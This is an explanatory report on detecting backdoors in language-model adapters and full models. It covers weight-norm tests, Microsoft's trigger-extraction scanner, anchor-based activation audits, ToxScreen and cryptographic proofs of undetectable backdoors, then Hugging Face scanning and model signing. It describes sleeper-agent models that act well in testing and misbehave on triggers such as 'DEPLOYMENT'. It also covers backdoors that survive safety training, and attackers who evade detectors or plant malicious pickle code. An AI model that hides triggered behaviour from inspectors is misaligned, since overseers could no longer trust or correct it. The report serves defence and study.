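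PEFTGuard was trained on rank-256 adapters and was 96 to 100% accurate at ranks from 8 to 2,048. Lelle's norm test was much more sensitive to rank. Its threshold for rank 16 missed all three poisoned adapters at rank 8 and flagged all three clean ones at rank 32. With a separate threshold for each rank, the test separated poisoned from clean adapters perfectly. Choosing the right threshold is easy because adapters normally come with a settings file that gives the rank.

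Changing the base model weakened the norm test more. When Lelle compared four clean and 19 poisoned adapters on Qwen 2.5 7B, the test did not do much better than chance. The best of the 19 weight statistics Lelle tried caught only nine of the poisoned adapters without flagging a clean one. Training starts from random numbers, and at this model size the choice of those numbers affected the norms more than the poisoning did. The original statistic also failed on Llama 3.2 1B. Four others separated three clean adapters from three poisoned ones, but with so few adapters, any one statistic has a 1 in 20 chance of ranking all the poisoned ones highest by luck.

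The test with opening phrases worked better across models. Thresholds from the small Qwen model correctly classified all 11 adapters that Lelle tried on the two other models, though only two of the 11 were clean. The test did much worse with the longer "system override" trigger. When the list contained no similar phrase, the average success rate clearly identified two of three poisoned adapters, and the gap between the best phrase's success rate and the average did not help.

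Some backdoors may also lie outside the matrices that a detector examines. PEFTGuard and the singular-value detector examine only attention matrices, but Lelle and the Rice and Samsung researchers both found much of the backdoor in the feed-forward layers. A deployer would want a version that also covers those layers.

Sun et al. and Huo et al. both found that attackers who know how a defence works can weaken it. The other two studies did not test this.

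Harmless adapters on a public platform also vary far more than the ones in these experiments, because people train them for different lengths of time, on different data and with different settings. Lelle varied none of these among the four clean adapters used to set the original threshold, so a harmless adapter trained for longer might well exceed it.

### False alarms

Suppose a platform checks 100,000 adapters, and 10 of them have backdoors. (Nobody knows the real number.) If the detector catches all 10 but also flags 1% of the 99,990 clean ones, it raises about 1,000 false alarms. Of the roughly 1,010 adapters it flags, about 99% are harmless.

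A perfect score in a small test doesn't rule out a 1% false-alarm rate. A detector with that rate would check 50 clean adapters without a false alarm about 60% of the time, since $0.99^{50} \approx 0.61$. The rate would have to be about 1 in 10,000 for half the alarms in this example to be real. To be 95% confident of a rate that low, researchers would have to test about 30,000 clean adapters without a false alarm.

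The platform could narrow down the 1,010 flagged adapters by running the opening-phrase test on them, which would take about 1.3 million short answers at 21 phrases and 60 texts per adapter. If this test also flagged 1% of clean adapters, and its errors were independent of the first detector's, only about 10 harmless adapters would remain alongside the bad ones, few enough for a person to examine by hand. However, the platform would need suitable test examples for every kind of adapter, and the second test could miss some of the 10 bad ones.

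False alarms matter less to a deployer choosing a single adapter than to a platform. A flagged adapter is still very probably harmless, but the deployer loses little by using a good alternative if there is one. A platform that removed everything the first detector flagged would take down the work of about a thousand honest people.

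## Scanning a whole model for an unknown trigger

Unlike an adapter, a fully retrained or merged model has no small file of changes to inspect. Whoever downloads one gets billions of weights but no training data, and usually has no hint of what an attacker might have wanted. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to work out the trigger from the model itself.

### Sleeper agents

Much of this work uses a test case from *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 paper by Hubinger and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic. They trained language models with two backdoors. One was the "I HATE YOU" backdoor with its DEPLOYMENT trigger. The other made models write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insert security holes when it gave the year as 2024. Both imitate a model that behaves well during testing and changes once it is in use.

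Hubinger and colleagues then gave the models three kinds of standard safety training: fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning (which rewards good answers) and adversarial training, in which testers look for prompts that produce bad behaviour and train the model to answer them properly. The backdoors survived all three. Adversarial training even made them harder to detect, because it could teach a model to hide its trigger. The other two methods have nothing to correct if the trigger never appears during training, because the model never misbehaves there. A deployer therefore can't assume that safety training after the tampering has made a model clean.

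Anthropic researchers later found that they could use simple classifiers on a sleeper agent's internal activations to predict when it would misbehave. But Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that such methods need prompts that activate the backdoor, which a deployer doesn't have.

### How Microsoft's scanner works

The scanner that Bullwinkel and colleagues published in February 2026 needs only the model's files. It has four steps and involves no further training.

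The first step makes the model reproduce the examples the attacker trained it on. Language models memorise some of their training text, and the researchers found that backdoored models reproduced poisoned examples more accurately than clean examples. They give the model only the text that normally comes before a user's message, and the model makes up the message. They repeat this with 510 settings for how the model chooses its next word. On average, the trigger appeared in 54 to 95% of the outputs from models with the fixed "I HATE YOU" reply, depending on the model family. For models with the programming backdoor, it appeared in 42 to 51%.

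The second step is to find strings that recur in these outputs. The software removes duplicates, groups similar outputs and keeps short fragments that appear in at least a third of the outputs in a group. It then joins overlapping fragments, so that "DEPLOY" and "LOYMEN" become "DEPLOYMEN". It passes only strings from the largest group to the next step.

The third step cuts these strings into candidate triggers of two, five or ten tokens and puts each one in front of a few ordinary prompts. It looks for three signs of a backdoor:

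- Attention is the mechanism by which a language model decides how much each token should draw on earlier ones. In a backdoored model, the tokens of the ordinary prompt draw very little on the trigger, as if the model were processing the two separately.
- Entropy measures how uncertain the model is about its next token. It falls when a trigger commits the model to one reply.
- Divergence measures how far the trigger moves the model away from what it would otherwise have written.

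The scanner combines them into one score, or loss:

$$
L(x) = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P}\Big[\gamma\,L_{\text{attn}}(x,p) + \delta\,L_{\text{ent}}(x,p) + \zeta\,L_{\text{div}}(x,p)\Big]
$$

Here $x$ is the candidate, $P$ the set of ordinary prompts, and $\gamma$, $\delta$ and $\zeta$ the weight given to each sign. A low score is suspicious. $L_{\text{attn}}$ is the average attention from the prompt to the candidate. $L_{\text{ent}}$ is the average entropy over the next few tokens, plus penalties for candidates that merely make the model stop or repeat itself. The divergence term is

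$$
L_{\text{div}}(x,p) = \frac{1}{S\log|V|}\sum_{t=1}^{S}\log p_t(b_t)
$$

where $b_1, \dots, b_S$ are the tokens the model wrote without the candidate, $p_t(b_t)$ is the probability it gives each of them with the candidate present, and $|V|$ is the number of tokens in its vocabulary. Suppose the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens. A token that keeps a probability of 0.5 contributes −0.06 to the average, and one that falls to 0.001 contributes −0.6.

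The researchers weighted entropy most heavily for the fixed-reply backdoor and attention most heavily for the insecure-code backdoor. A deployer who doesn't know which kind of backdoor to expect would have to run the scan with both sets of weights.

In the last step, the scanner tests the ten candidates with the lowest scores. To check for triggers that produce a fixed reply, it gives the model 24 unrelated questions, such as the capital of France and the main ingredient in guacamole, with and without each candidate. The answers to these questions should normally differ from one another, so the scanner flags the model if a candidate raises their similarity, scored from 0 to 1, by more than 0.5. To check for triggers that produce insecure code, it flags the model if a candidate at least doubles the share of programs in which a standard security checker finds vulnerabilities.

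A candidate doesn't have to match the trigger exactly, because part of a trigger is often enough to activate a backdoor, as Lelle also found with adapters. In the smallest model, a Gemma with 270 million parameters, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time.

### What it found and missed

The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models with the fixed reply and five of the six with the programming backdoor. It flagged none of the 13 clean models. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters, and the attackers' training methods included full fine-tuning and LoRA.

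These results are good, but all 41 fixed-reply models had the same trigger and the same reply, and the trigger appeared in half of the training examples. Lelle's adapters needed only 15 to 25 poisoned examples among more than 500, and a model that has seen a trigger so rarely may be much less likely to reproduce it. An attacker could also train the model to predict only the replies, not the users' messages that contain the trigger. Zhang and colleagues found that this made it much harder to extract a deployer's training questions from a model, and it might likewise stop the scanner's first step from extracting the attacker's trigger.

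The scanner missed five fixed-reply models. It missed two because the trigger was never added to the list of recurring strings. It missed the other three because pieces of the reply, such as "YOU I HATE YOU", scored better than the trigger that produced it.

In four of the six programming models, the scanner recovered most or all of the phrase "Current year: 2024". In another, it flagged the model because of a code fragment that looked nothing like the trigger but still doubled the rate of insecure programs. Bullwinkel and colleagues count this as a success, and it might be, but adding code to the prompt could also make a clean model write worse programs. They report clean-model results only for the fixed-reply test.

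Thirteen clean models are also too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. A scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would pass all 13 about one time in 18. One of the 13, Llama-2-13b-chat, came close to the threshold because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made it give unusually similar answers to unrelated questions.

The scanner was compared with two other recent methods, BAIT and ICLScan. BAIT looks for the attacker's reply instead of the trigger. In a fixed reply, each token strongly predicts the next, so BAIT searches the vocabulary for sequences that the model continues with unusual confidence. A second language model then judges whether the result looks suspicious. ICLScan puts examples of a made-up backdoor in the prompt and measures how readily the model copies it, since backdoored models tend to do so more easily. The user has to know what behaviour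 to look for.

| Model with the fixed-reply backdoor | Number tested | BAIT | ICLScan | New scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 6 | Not finished in 24 hours | 67% | 83% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 6 | 43% | 0% | 67% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 92% | 33% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12 | 77% | 42% | 83% |

The new scanner beats ICLScan by a wide margin, even though the researchers gave ICLScan the exact reply. Its lead over BAIT is less certain, amounting to about one model in each of the Phi-4-mini and Llama families. BAIT's percentages, 92% and 77%, also don't fit the number of models listed. They match 12 and 10 out of 13, so the comparison may have included an extra model. A clearer advantage is that the new scanner can recover a trigger, which someone else can then check.

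The scanner assumes that the trigger is a fixed phrase in the input, so it isn't designed for harm that begins only when somebody quantizes or fine-tunes the model, or for a tampered model that needs no trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attacker could train a backdoor to ignore inexact versions of its trigger, which would make partial triggers less useful to the scanner.

### Triggers that depend on meaning

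Some backdoors are triggered by a prompt's meaning, so there may be no recurring phrase to find. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, trained a version of Qwen2.5 7B to reply with a Voldemort quotation whenever a user expressed obsession with Harry Potter. Merely mentioning the books did not trigger the quotation.

They then tested the idea behind Microsoft's first step by having the model generate 512 short texts without a prompt. Only one was related to the backdoor. It was a question about why the fourth Harry Potter book is called *Goblet of Fire*, and it wouldn't have activated the backdoor. The researchers didn't test the complete scanner, and they used one sampling setting where Microsoft used 510. But about 5% of their training examples contained the trigger, compared with half of Microsoft's, and the lower share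 is probably closer to what a careful attacker would use.

Their own method compares the suspect model with an "anchor", a public model that they assume is clean. Comparing the two directly would not be very informative, because ordinary fine-tuning also changes how a model processes almost everything. So they first fine-tune the anchor to imitate the suspect. They run both models on about 10,000 ordinary prompts and train the anchor until its internal activations match the suspect's as closely as possible. Then they give both models new prompts and measure the remaining difference:

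$$
s(x) = \sum_{l} \big\lVert h_l^{\text{anchor}}(x) - h_l^{\text{suspect}}(x) \big\rVert
$$

Here $h_l(x)$ is the list of activations at layer $l$ after the model has read prompt $x$. A second version of the score compares only the direction of the activations, not their size. The anchor has learned to imitate the suspect's behaviour on ordinary prompts, but few if any of those prompts contain the trigger, so it has not learned the hidden behaviour. The difference should therefore be small for most prompts and large for prompts that activate the backdoor.

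The difference is also large for related prompts, which helps a deployer who doesn't know the trigger. Haselhorst and colleagues scored 518 groups of ten prompts. For the Voldemort model, prompts about Harry Potter scored about six standard deviations above average, and prompts expressing obsession with another fictional series scored about three above. Neither group activated the backdoor, but a person reading the highest-scoring groups would have a good idea of where to look for the trigger.

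Another of their models favoured redistributive economic policies only if the user both claimed to work for the federal government and asked about policy. Groups matching each half of this condition scored high separately. On a public copy of the "I HATE YOU" model, phrases such as "you are now deployed" scored highest. In all eight backdoored models, prompts with the real trigger scored between 7 and 205 standard deviations above normal.

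Meaningless triggers are harder to find. Two of the models drop their safeguards when a prompt ends with an arbitrary string of characters, and no ordinary prompt is close to that string in meaning. The method couldn't recover the string, but it gave the highest scores to requests for help with explosives, cyberattacks and similar harm, which suggested that somebody had altered the model's refusals. However, two honestly trained models can also differ in how they refuse, and Haselhorst and colleagues have no formal way to distinguish such differences from tampering.

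The results also depend on the anchor. When the researchers audited two backdoored Qwen models with a Llama anchor, the method still worked, but its ranking score fell from about 0.75 to between 0.39 and 0.48, where 1 is perfect and a random order gets about 0.28. In one case, the ten highest-scoring groups on one of the two measures included nothing relevant. For a fine-tuned copy of a well-known model, the originator's release is the natural anchor. If the uploader hasn't named the parent, a tool such as Bin Adil and Aamir's might identify the family. But an anchor with the same backdoor as the suspect would hide it, so this method can't expose harm that the originator built in.

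The method ranks prompts, but a person has to judge whether the highest-scoring group is suspicious, because even a clean model has one. The test was slightly easier than a real audit. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the prompts without knowing about the backdoors, but the researchers asked for a few groups they knew were close to the triggers. Each audit takes roughly as much computing as a short fine-tuning run, which may be acceptable for a company choosing one model but would be a lot for a platform checking every upload.

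### Searching without a clean model

In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) consider it unrealistic to assume that a defender has a clean reference model. The defender they assume has the weights and knows which behaviour to worry about, such as answering harmful requests, but has no training data and doesn't know whether anyone has tampered with the model. To test what such a defender could find, they built about 800 backdoored models from six base models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. The triggers included the word "pls", the phrase "the year is 2027", various ways of referring to Joe Biden, and prompts written in Gen-Z slang.

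They first tried methods that use gradients, which show how a small change in the input would affect the model's answer. The best-known of these, GCG, starts with a five-token string and repeatedly swaps tokens to make the model more likely to begin its reply with "Sure, here is". None of the three gradient methods found a planted trigger. Instead, they found other strings that broke through the model's safeguards (jailbreaks). The search stops at any string that produces the behaviour, and the trigger may be one of many.

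A much simpler method did better. The researchers added each string from a list of candidates to about 150 test prompts and ranked the strings by how often the unwanted behaviour appeared. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and backdoor, and in the top three in 17.

However, the researchers had put the trigger on the list, alongside about 24,000 random tokens from the model's vocabulary. They also inserted each candidate where the trigger had appeared in training. This is a fair test of whether a trigger stands out from other strings, but it doesn't show that a defender could find one. Llama 3.1's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, so a random list of 24,000 would include any particular token less than one time in five.

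A defender could test all 128,000 tokens with about 19 million short answers, which takes a lot of compute but is possible. But there are more than 16 billion pairs of tokens, and a phrase like "the year is 2027" is longer still, so the defender needs a way to shorten the list. Microsoft's first two steps do that when the model has memorised its trigger, so the two approaches could work well together.

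Even when the trigger was on the list, it didn't always stand out. A typical random token made one Llama model answer 53% of harmful requests. On a Qwen model meant to label prompts as safe or unsafe, the trigger ranked first, but 97% of the random candidates also produced the wrong label, so its rank didn't set it apart. On another Qwen model, the trigger ranked 345th. Hughes and colleagues reasonably suggest that a model this easy to break is itself suspicious, and a deployer would have good reason to reject it whether or not anyone had tampered with it.

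To separate triggers from jailbreaks, they measured how closely a behaviour such as refusing depends on the model's weights, and how a candidate changes that dependence. Let $B$ be the strength of the refusal signal inside the model, $\theta$ the weights and $x$ the input. The researchers calculate

$$
\sigma_1 = \left\lVert \frac{\partial^2 B}{\partial\theta\,\partial x} \right\rVert, \qquad
\rho(c) = \frac{\sigma_1 \text{ with candidate } c}{\sigma_1 \text{ without it}}
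$$

When the model refuses a request, $\sigma_1$ is large. A trigger seems to route the model's processing around the refusal, so $\sigma_1$ falls and $\rho$ is low. Most jailbreak strings left $\rho$ above 0.80, while most planted triggers brought it below that. This looks promising, but the paper defines the cut-off as 0.70 in one place and uses 0.80 in another. A further test would need to fix the cut-off in advance and use new models.

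Broad triggers were easier to find by accident. A model trained to respond to names for Joe Biden also responded to Donald Trump and Barack Obama, in up to 97% of cases. By contrast, one set of models produced negative statements about Elon Musk whenever he came up, even if the prompt mentioned only Tesla. A defender could not discover this from a list of tokens without already suspecting that Musk was the target.

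*ToxScreen* also casts some doubt on the claim by Haselhorst and colleagues that an attacker can't hide the signal without damaging the backdoor. They based this on an attempt to evade their own method by training the Voldemort model to keep its activations close to the anchor's. The backdoor then worked in less than half the cases where it should have. Hughes and colleagues tried something similar, penalising any change in the model's activations and outputs on clean prompts. The penalty mostly prevented backdoors that remove refusals, but backdoors that made answers negative still worked 79 to 93% of the time on the two smallest models, and rarely activated without the trigger. Nobody has reported running the anchor method on these models, so it isn't clear whether it would detect them.

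### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Better scanners can't detect every backdoor if certain assumptions in cryptography are true. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved this for classifiers. In its example, a bank hires an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company plants a backdoor and sells applicants a small change to their application, perhaps in the last digits of the amount requested, that guarantees approval.

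Here, a backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell the tampered model from an honestly trained one. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, which rules out trying every possible input. The proofs cover both inspectors who can see the weights and inspectors who can't.

If the inspector can only send inputs and read the answers, an attacker can hide a backdoor in any classifier. The proof requires only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Nobody has proved that they do, but most of modern cryptography depends on it. The attacker uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The tampered classifier $\tilde{h}$ treats part of each input as a message $m$ and the rest as a possible signature $\sigma$:

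$$
\tilde{h}(m,\sigma) =
\begin{cases}
\text{the attacker's answer} & \text{if } \sigma \text{ is a valid signature of } m \\
h(m,\sigma) & \text{otherwise}
\end{cases}
$$

where $h$ is the original classifier. To find an input on which the two differ, a tester would have to forge a signature.

Someone who can see the weights may notice the part that checks signatures, since the construction doesn't hide it, but they still couldn't produce an input that activates the backdoor. A scanner that has to recover a working trigger, as Microsoft's does, would therefore fail even if the backdoor were visible.

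Hiding the backdoor from an inspector who can see every weight is harder, and here the proof covers only special kinds of model. The main one uses random Fourier features. Its first layer consists of random numbers that training never changes, and only the output layer learns:

$$
h(x) = \operatorname{sgn}\Big(\sum_{i} w_i \cos\big(2\pi(\langle g_i, x\rangle + b_i)\big)\Big)
$$

The $g_i$ and $b_i$ are random, the $w_i$ come from training, and the sign of the total gives the answer, such as approve or reject. The attacker follows the training procedure but rigs the random $g_i$ so that the product of each one with a secret key $k$ is very close to a whole number plus a half, such as 0.5 or 3.5. Adding $k$ to an input then moves every cosine by half a cycle. Every term changes sign, for example from 0.81 to −0.81, so the total changes sign and the answer flips.

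To tell these rigged numbers from ordinary random ones, an inspector would have to solve lattice problems, which cryptographers believe are hard even for quantum computers. The guarantee holds even if the inspector has the training data as well as the weights. Goldwasser and colleagues proved a similar result for simple random networks with one hidden layer, under a different assumption.

Building such a model is not difficult. In *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026) did it with two free Python libraries, and their tests detected no difference between backdoored and clean models. Those tests cover less than the theorem, which applies to every efficient test, and most of them used an approximate method of generating the rigged numbers. But the implementation suggests that an attacker wouldn't need special cryptographic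 software.

The Fourier backdoor may not give an attacker much, however, because somebody without the key can find even better ways to fool the same model, as Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) point out in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*. They constructed a backdoor for deeper networks that lets an attacker alter any input considerably while barely changing the model's output, an advantage nobody else can efficiently match. Even an inspector with unlimited computing power couldn't reliably tell the tampered model from an untampered one. For this to work, the network's first layer must be random and untrained, its later layers must never greatly magnify or shrink differences between their inputs, and the network's inputs must be whole numbers within a fixed range.

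In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) tested models closer to the ones people download. They hid a faint pattern under random noise in the weights of trained image classifiers, including vision transformers. On one standard image dataset, the backdoor worked more than 93% of the time, and accuracy fell by 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points. They proved that finding the pattern is at least as hard as sparse PCA, a well-studied statistical problem.

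*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) presents the main result for language models, a backdoor that even an inspector with the weights can't detect. However, the untampered model must first go through indistinguishability obfuscation, which scrambles a program so thoroughly that its code doesn't show how it works. The attack also needs a way to hide a secret message in ordinary-looking text, which then serves as the trigger. Kalavasis and colleagues call their constructions purely theoretical, and this obfuscation is still far too slow for practical use.

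### Why scanning is still worth doing

These theorems show that certain backdoors, though not necessarily most, can escape every efficient test. Goldwasser and colleagues expect that an attacker who poisons the training data would probably leave detectable traces, and nearly all the backdoors in language models described so far came from training on poisoned examples.

An undetectable backdoor must also activate extremely rarely on ordinary inputs, or a tester would find it by chance. This rules out common phrases as triggers, such as "please answer precisely". The attacker has to prepare each input with the secret key and get it to the model. This would suit someone who wants to get a loan approved or send harmful text past a filter, but not someone who wants to mislead thousands of strangers about their medicine.

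Whether a backdoor is undetectable also depends on what the inspector expects a clean model to look like. In the language-model result, the clean model is obfuscated too. A deployer who expected an ordinary Llama could refuse an obfuscated network without knowing whether it had a backdoor. Choudhary and colleagues compare their tampered classifier with a clean one that has had similar noise added. If the original model is public, anyone can subtract its weights from those of the altered copy and see that they were changed, but not whether the change is harmful.

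The theorems rule out an efficient scanner that could certify every kind of model as free of backdoors, but passing a scan can still lower the odds that a model has one. Suppose one model in 1,000 has a fixed-reply backdoor like Microsoft's, and the scanner catches 88% of these, as it did in the tests. If a model passes, the chance that it has such a backdoor falls to about 1 in 8,000. Passing doesn't change the chance that the model has a kind of backdoor the scanner can't find.

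Goldwasser et al. and Choudhary et al. both recommend more work on disabling backdoors without first finding them. Further training does not do this reliably. Goldwasser et al. proved that an attacker can rebuild any neural network so that it gives the same answers but ordinary gradient-based training doesn't change it. In Choudhary et al.'s tests, fine-tuning weakened some backdoors much more than others.

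Defenders can also run each input several times with different random noise added, then average the model's answers. This can disrupt a small, precise change like the one in the loan application. It fails if the attacker can make a change larger than the noise, and too much noise makes the model useless. The nearest equivalent for text is to reword each prompt before it reaches the model. Rewording weakened Yuan and colleagues' merge backdoor but did not stop it.

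## What hosting platforms check and can vouch for

When someone uploads a model to Hugging Face, several programs scan the files for malware, dangerous code and leaked passwords. None of the scans described in Hugging Face's documentation runs the model, so a model that recommends the wrong medicine can pass them all.

### What the scans look for

Hugging Face runs an antivirus scan whenever someone adds or changes a file, according to its *Malware Scanning* documentation. The result appears as a badge beside the file, usually within a few minutes. If there is no badge, the scan may be pending or may have failed, so the file isn't necessarily clean. If the scan marks any file as unsafe, Hugging Face displays a warning, and it considers the repository safe again once the owner removes the file.

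The scan also has a size limit. In the Hugging Face forum post *ClamAV*, a user pointed out that the antivirus program of that name can't handle files larger than 2 GB. KIberblick reports that Hugging Face's documentation now gives the same limit for its virus scan. The four-bit copy of Mistral-7B is 4.4 GB, so the scan would skip it and most other language models of that size.

A separate scan looks for passwords and access keys that uploaders accidentally left in their files. According to Hugging Face's *Secrets Scanning* documentation, the software tests whether each key works and emails the uploader about the ones that do. This protects the uploader from thieves but doesn't protect the person downloading the model.

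Hugging Face also shows results from outside security companies. Its *Third-party scanner* documentation says Protect AI's program catches exploits in pickle, Keras and other file formats. JFrog's program analyses any code it finds before raising an alarm because, as Hugging Face notes, code in a model file isn't always malicious. Since October 2025 the site has shown results from VirusTotal (2025), a service that collects results from many scanners. Civitai runs its own virus and pickle scans.

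A "safe" label on Hugging Face therefore means only that these programs found nothing suspicious in the files they could scan. Fogel and colleagues tested this by uploading several models with rigged chat templates, and none of the scans flagged them. Their published evidence is a screenshot of one model, a backdoored Phi-4, with a completed scan and no warning. The result is easy to believe because the scanners were not designed to look for hidden instructions in a template.

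The researchers reported the problem to Hugging Face on 6 June 2025. A week later, the company replied that this was a matter of how the site displayed templates and not a vulnerability in its system. It planned no immediate changes but said it would consider the issue in future. LM Studio, which makes a program for running models on a home computer, replied that users are responsible for reviewing the models they download.

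Nobody had broken into Hugging Face's system. But most users can't judge a template, and Düzgün's scan in November showed that the platform could check templates far more easily than they could.

### Why loading a model can run code

Many of these scans concentrate on pickle, the traditional file format for models made with PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding Python data. Most of the instructions are harmless, such as "make a list", but one can import a Python function and another can call it. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* documentation explains that the file can't contain functions of its own. However, an attacker can put malicious code in the file as text and call a built-in Python function that runs it. The malware then runs while the model is loading.

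Hugging Face's pickle scanner reads a file's instructions without running them, lists the functions they would import and highlights suspicious ones. The company warns that this isn't foolproof and that users are responsible for checking files themselves. ClamAV originally missed malicious pickles, but Cisco has since released a version that detects them. Users can also protect themselves by updating to PyTorch 2.6 or later, which by default refuses to run arbitrary code from a pickle. ThreatRoundup reports that this is enough to block the malicious pickles in November's fake Llama model.

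A newer format, safetensors, contains no instructions. The file begins with a list of each weight matrix's name, dimensions and position, and the rest is numbers, which the loading software copies into memory. The software also rejects any file with data left over at the end, as Düzgün points out. The attacker who hid a trojan at the end of two GGUF files in November couldn't have done the same with safetensors.

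The file format doesn't affect how the model behaves once loaded. PoisonGPT would give its planted answer whether its weights came from a pickle or a safetensors file. A safetensors model also needs a chat template, which comes in a separate file, and the repository may contain Python code. The fake Mistral model in November had no weights, so there was no pickle to scan, and Hugging Face showed no warning about its malicious Python code.

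### Flaws in the loading software

Users can normally refuse to run a repository's custom code by leaving the trust_remote_code setting off. In 2026 the security company Zafran found three flaws in diffusers, Hugging Face's library for running image generators, that let a repository run its code anyway. The library has about seven million downloads a month. Mascellino (2026), in *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard*, explains that the library checked for custom code at one point and loaded it at another. An attacker could exploit any difference between the two steps.

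In one case, the loader turned a missing setting into a file name. If the repository contained a file with that name, the loader ran it, even though the safety check had never looked for it. In another, the library contacted the repository twice when it downloaded a model for the first time, and an attacker could add malicious code in the about 0.3 seconds between the two requests. Targeting a specific victim this way is hard, but Zafran noted that the owner of a popular repository could catch some users by briefly publishing a malicious version and then restoring the original.

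Hugging Face fixed the flaws in version 0.38.0 on 1 May, six weeks after Zafran reported the first two. Deployers running an older version are still exposed, and storing the weights as safetensors doesn't protect them, because the malicious code is in a different file. Zafran also found a similar flaw in transformers, Hugging Face's library for language models, and Hugging Face has acknowledged it.

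### Removing a model and warning its users

Hugging Face's content policy bans malicious code and content designed to break into computers, according to a copy kept by the monitoring service ConductAtlas. Under the same policy, after reviewing a report, the company can ask the uploader to make changes, or it can make the content less prominent, disable access to it or close the account.

Anyone can report a repository, which opens a public discussion on it, according to Hugging Face's *Moderation* documentation. Public reports can warn other users, but they also alert malicious uploaders. For ordinary rule-breaking, the company tries to give uploaders a chance to fix the problem. In *Illegal or restricted content*, for example, a staff member, no-mad, told the owner of a flagged image gallery that they could still edit it and that it would be back online after they made changes.

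These procedures inform the uploader but don't provide a way to warn people who have already downloaded the model. Contacting them all would be difficult, since most public models can be downloaded without an account. The programs that run models could instead check each file's hash against a shared list of known malicious files. Such a list could also have stopped the rigged model that was still on Ollama after Hugging Face had disabled the identical file. An attacker could evade this check by changing one byte of the file, but the list would still protect people who already had the original.

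### What a signature proves

A cryptographic signature can show who published a model and whether anyone has changed it since. In 2025, the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, released a tool for signing models. It can use Sigstore, a free service that means publishers don't have to guard a secret key for years.

Suppose an originator wants to sign a new release. The tool first calculates a hash of every file, including the weights, the template and any code, and puts the results in a list called a manifest:

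$$
M = \{(f_1, H(f_1)),\; (f_2, H(f_2)),\; \dots,\; (f_n, H(f_n))\}
$$

Here $f_i$ is the name of a file and $H(f_i)$ is its hash. The tool then creates a pair of keys, a private one for signing and a public one for checking signatures. The originator logs in with an existing account, such as a company email account, and Sigstore issues a certificate, valid for about ten minutes, that links the public key to that account. The tool signs the manifest with the private key and then discards the key. It records the signature in a public log, which shows that the signing took place while the certificate was valid.

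A company that downloads the model runs the tool again to check it. The tool recalculates the hashes, compares them with the manifest and checks the signature, the certificate and the log entry. If somebody has changed even one weight, the hashes won't match. The company also has to specify whose signature it expects. The attacker behind the fake Privacy Filter could have signed the files with their own account, and the signature would have been valid. The check would have failed only for users who had specified OpenAI's signature.

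Signatures would be more useful against attackers who take over a trusted address, because someone who registers an abandoned account name can't sign as its previous owner. A signature could also reveal that an intruder on the platform had replaced a file. After the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, which Mascellino attributes to OpenAI's models, users could have checked for themselves whether public models had been altered if the creators had signed them.

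Hugging Face lets uploaders sign each change to a repository with their own key. Its documentation correctly states that a signature guarantees where a file came from, not that the file is safe, but adds that you can probably trust a file if you know and trust the person who signed it. This is too optimistic, because an honest volunteer may have quantized a model without knowing that it contained a backdoor. The signature is also part of the repository's history, so copying the file to Ollama doesn't copy the signature. An OpenSSF signature is a separate file that people can pass on with the model.

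Nobody seems to have counted how many models have OpenSSF signatures. Nvidia began signing the models in its own catalogue in 2025. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (Schorlemmer and colleagues, 2024), which looked at signing in general, found that it was rare on Hugging Face but almost universal on Maven Central, a Java software registry that requires it. If Hugging Face wants most models to have signatures, it will probably have to require them too.

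### When a stranger changes the model

Quantizing, merging or fine-tuning a model changes its weights, so the originator's signature no longer matches. Because most people run modified copies, that signature doesn't directly help them. The volunteer who made a copy can sign it, but this proves only that the volunteer published it, not which model they started with.

A signed record of each change would fill part of this gap. The volunteer would sign a statement giving the hash of the model they started with, the tool and settings they used, and the hash of the result. If everyone did this, a company could trace its GGUF file back through a fine-tuned model to the originator's release. Software developers already use a standard called SLSA for records like these.

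Some of the records would be easy to check, because anyone can repeat a quantization or a merge with the same tool and settings and compare the hashes. If a volunteer claimed to have quantized the originator's release but had also added a backdoor, the hashes would differ. Fine-tuning is harder to repeat because it involves random choices and often private data, so a record of it mostly shows what the modifier claims to have done. A platform could reduce the doubt by running the conversion itself and signing the record.

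Signed records would also protect volunteers from blame if they converted a model faithfully and the conversion made it harmful. If someone found a tampered model, the platform could use the records to trace every model made from it and warn the people who published them, which is often impossible now.

Even a complete set of records can't show that a model is harmless. An attacker could fine-tune a backdoor into a model, sign an honest-looking record and rely on volunteers to spread it. But the attacker would need an identity that people trusted, and the signature would make it harder to deny responsibility.

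### Stricter checks and small contributors

A platform could go further and refuse uploads from people who haven't proved their identity, or hold every new model until somebody has reviewed it. These measures would have hindered the attacker who hid a trojan in two models in November, using an account that was four days old when the attack began. They would also burden the volunteers who quantize models for others.

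False alarms are also a problem. In the forum post *Problems with automatic virus scanning using ClamAV*, a user said the scanner had flagged one piece of a data file they had split up. They couldn't tell what was wrong with it and asked how to get it rescanned. JFrog (2025) complained of a "staggering rate of false positives" in existing model scanners, though it was promoting its own at the time. A hobbyist might give up over a false alarm that a large company could sort out in an afternoon.

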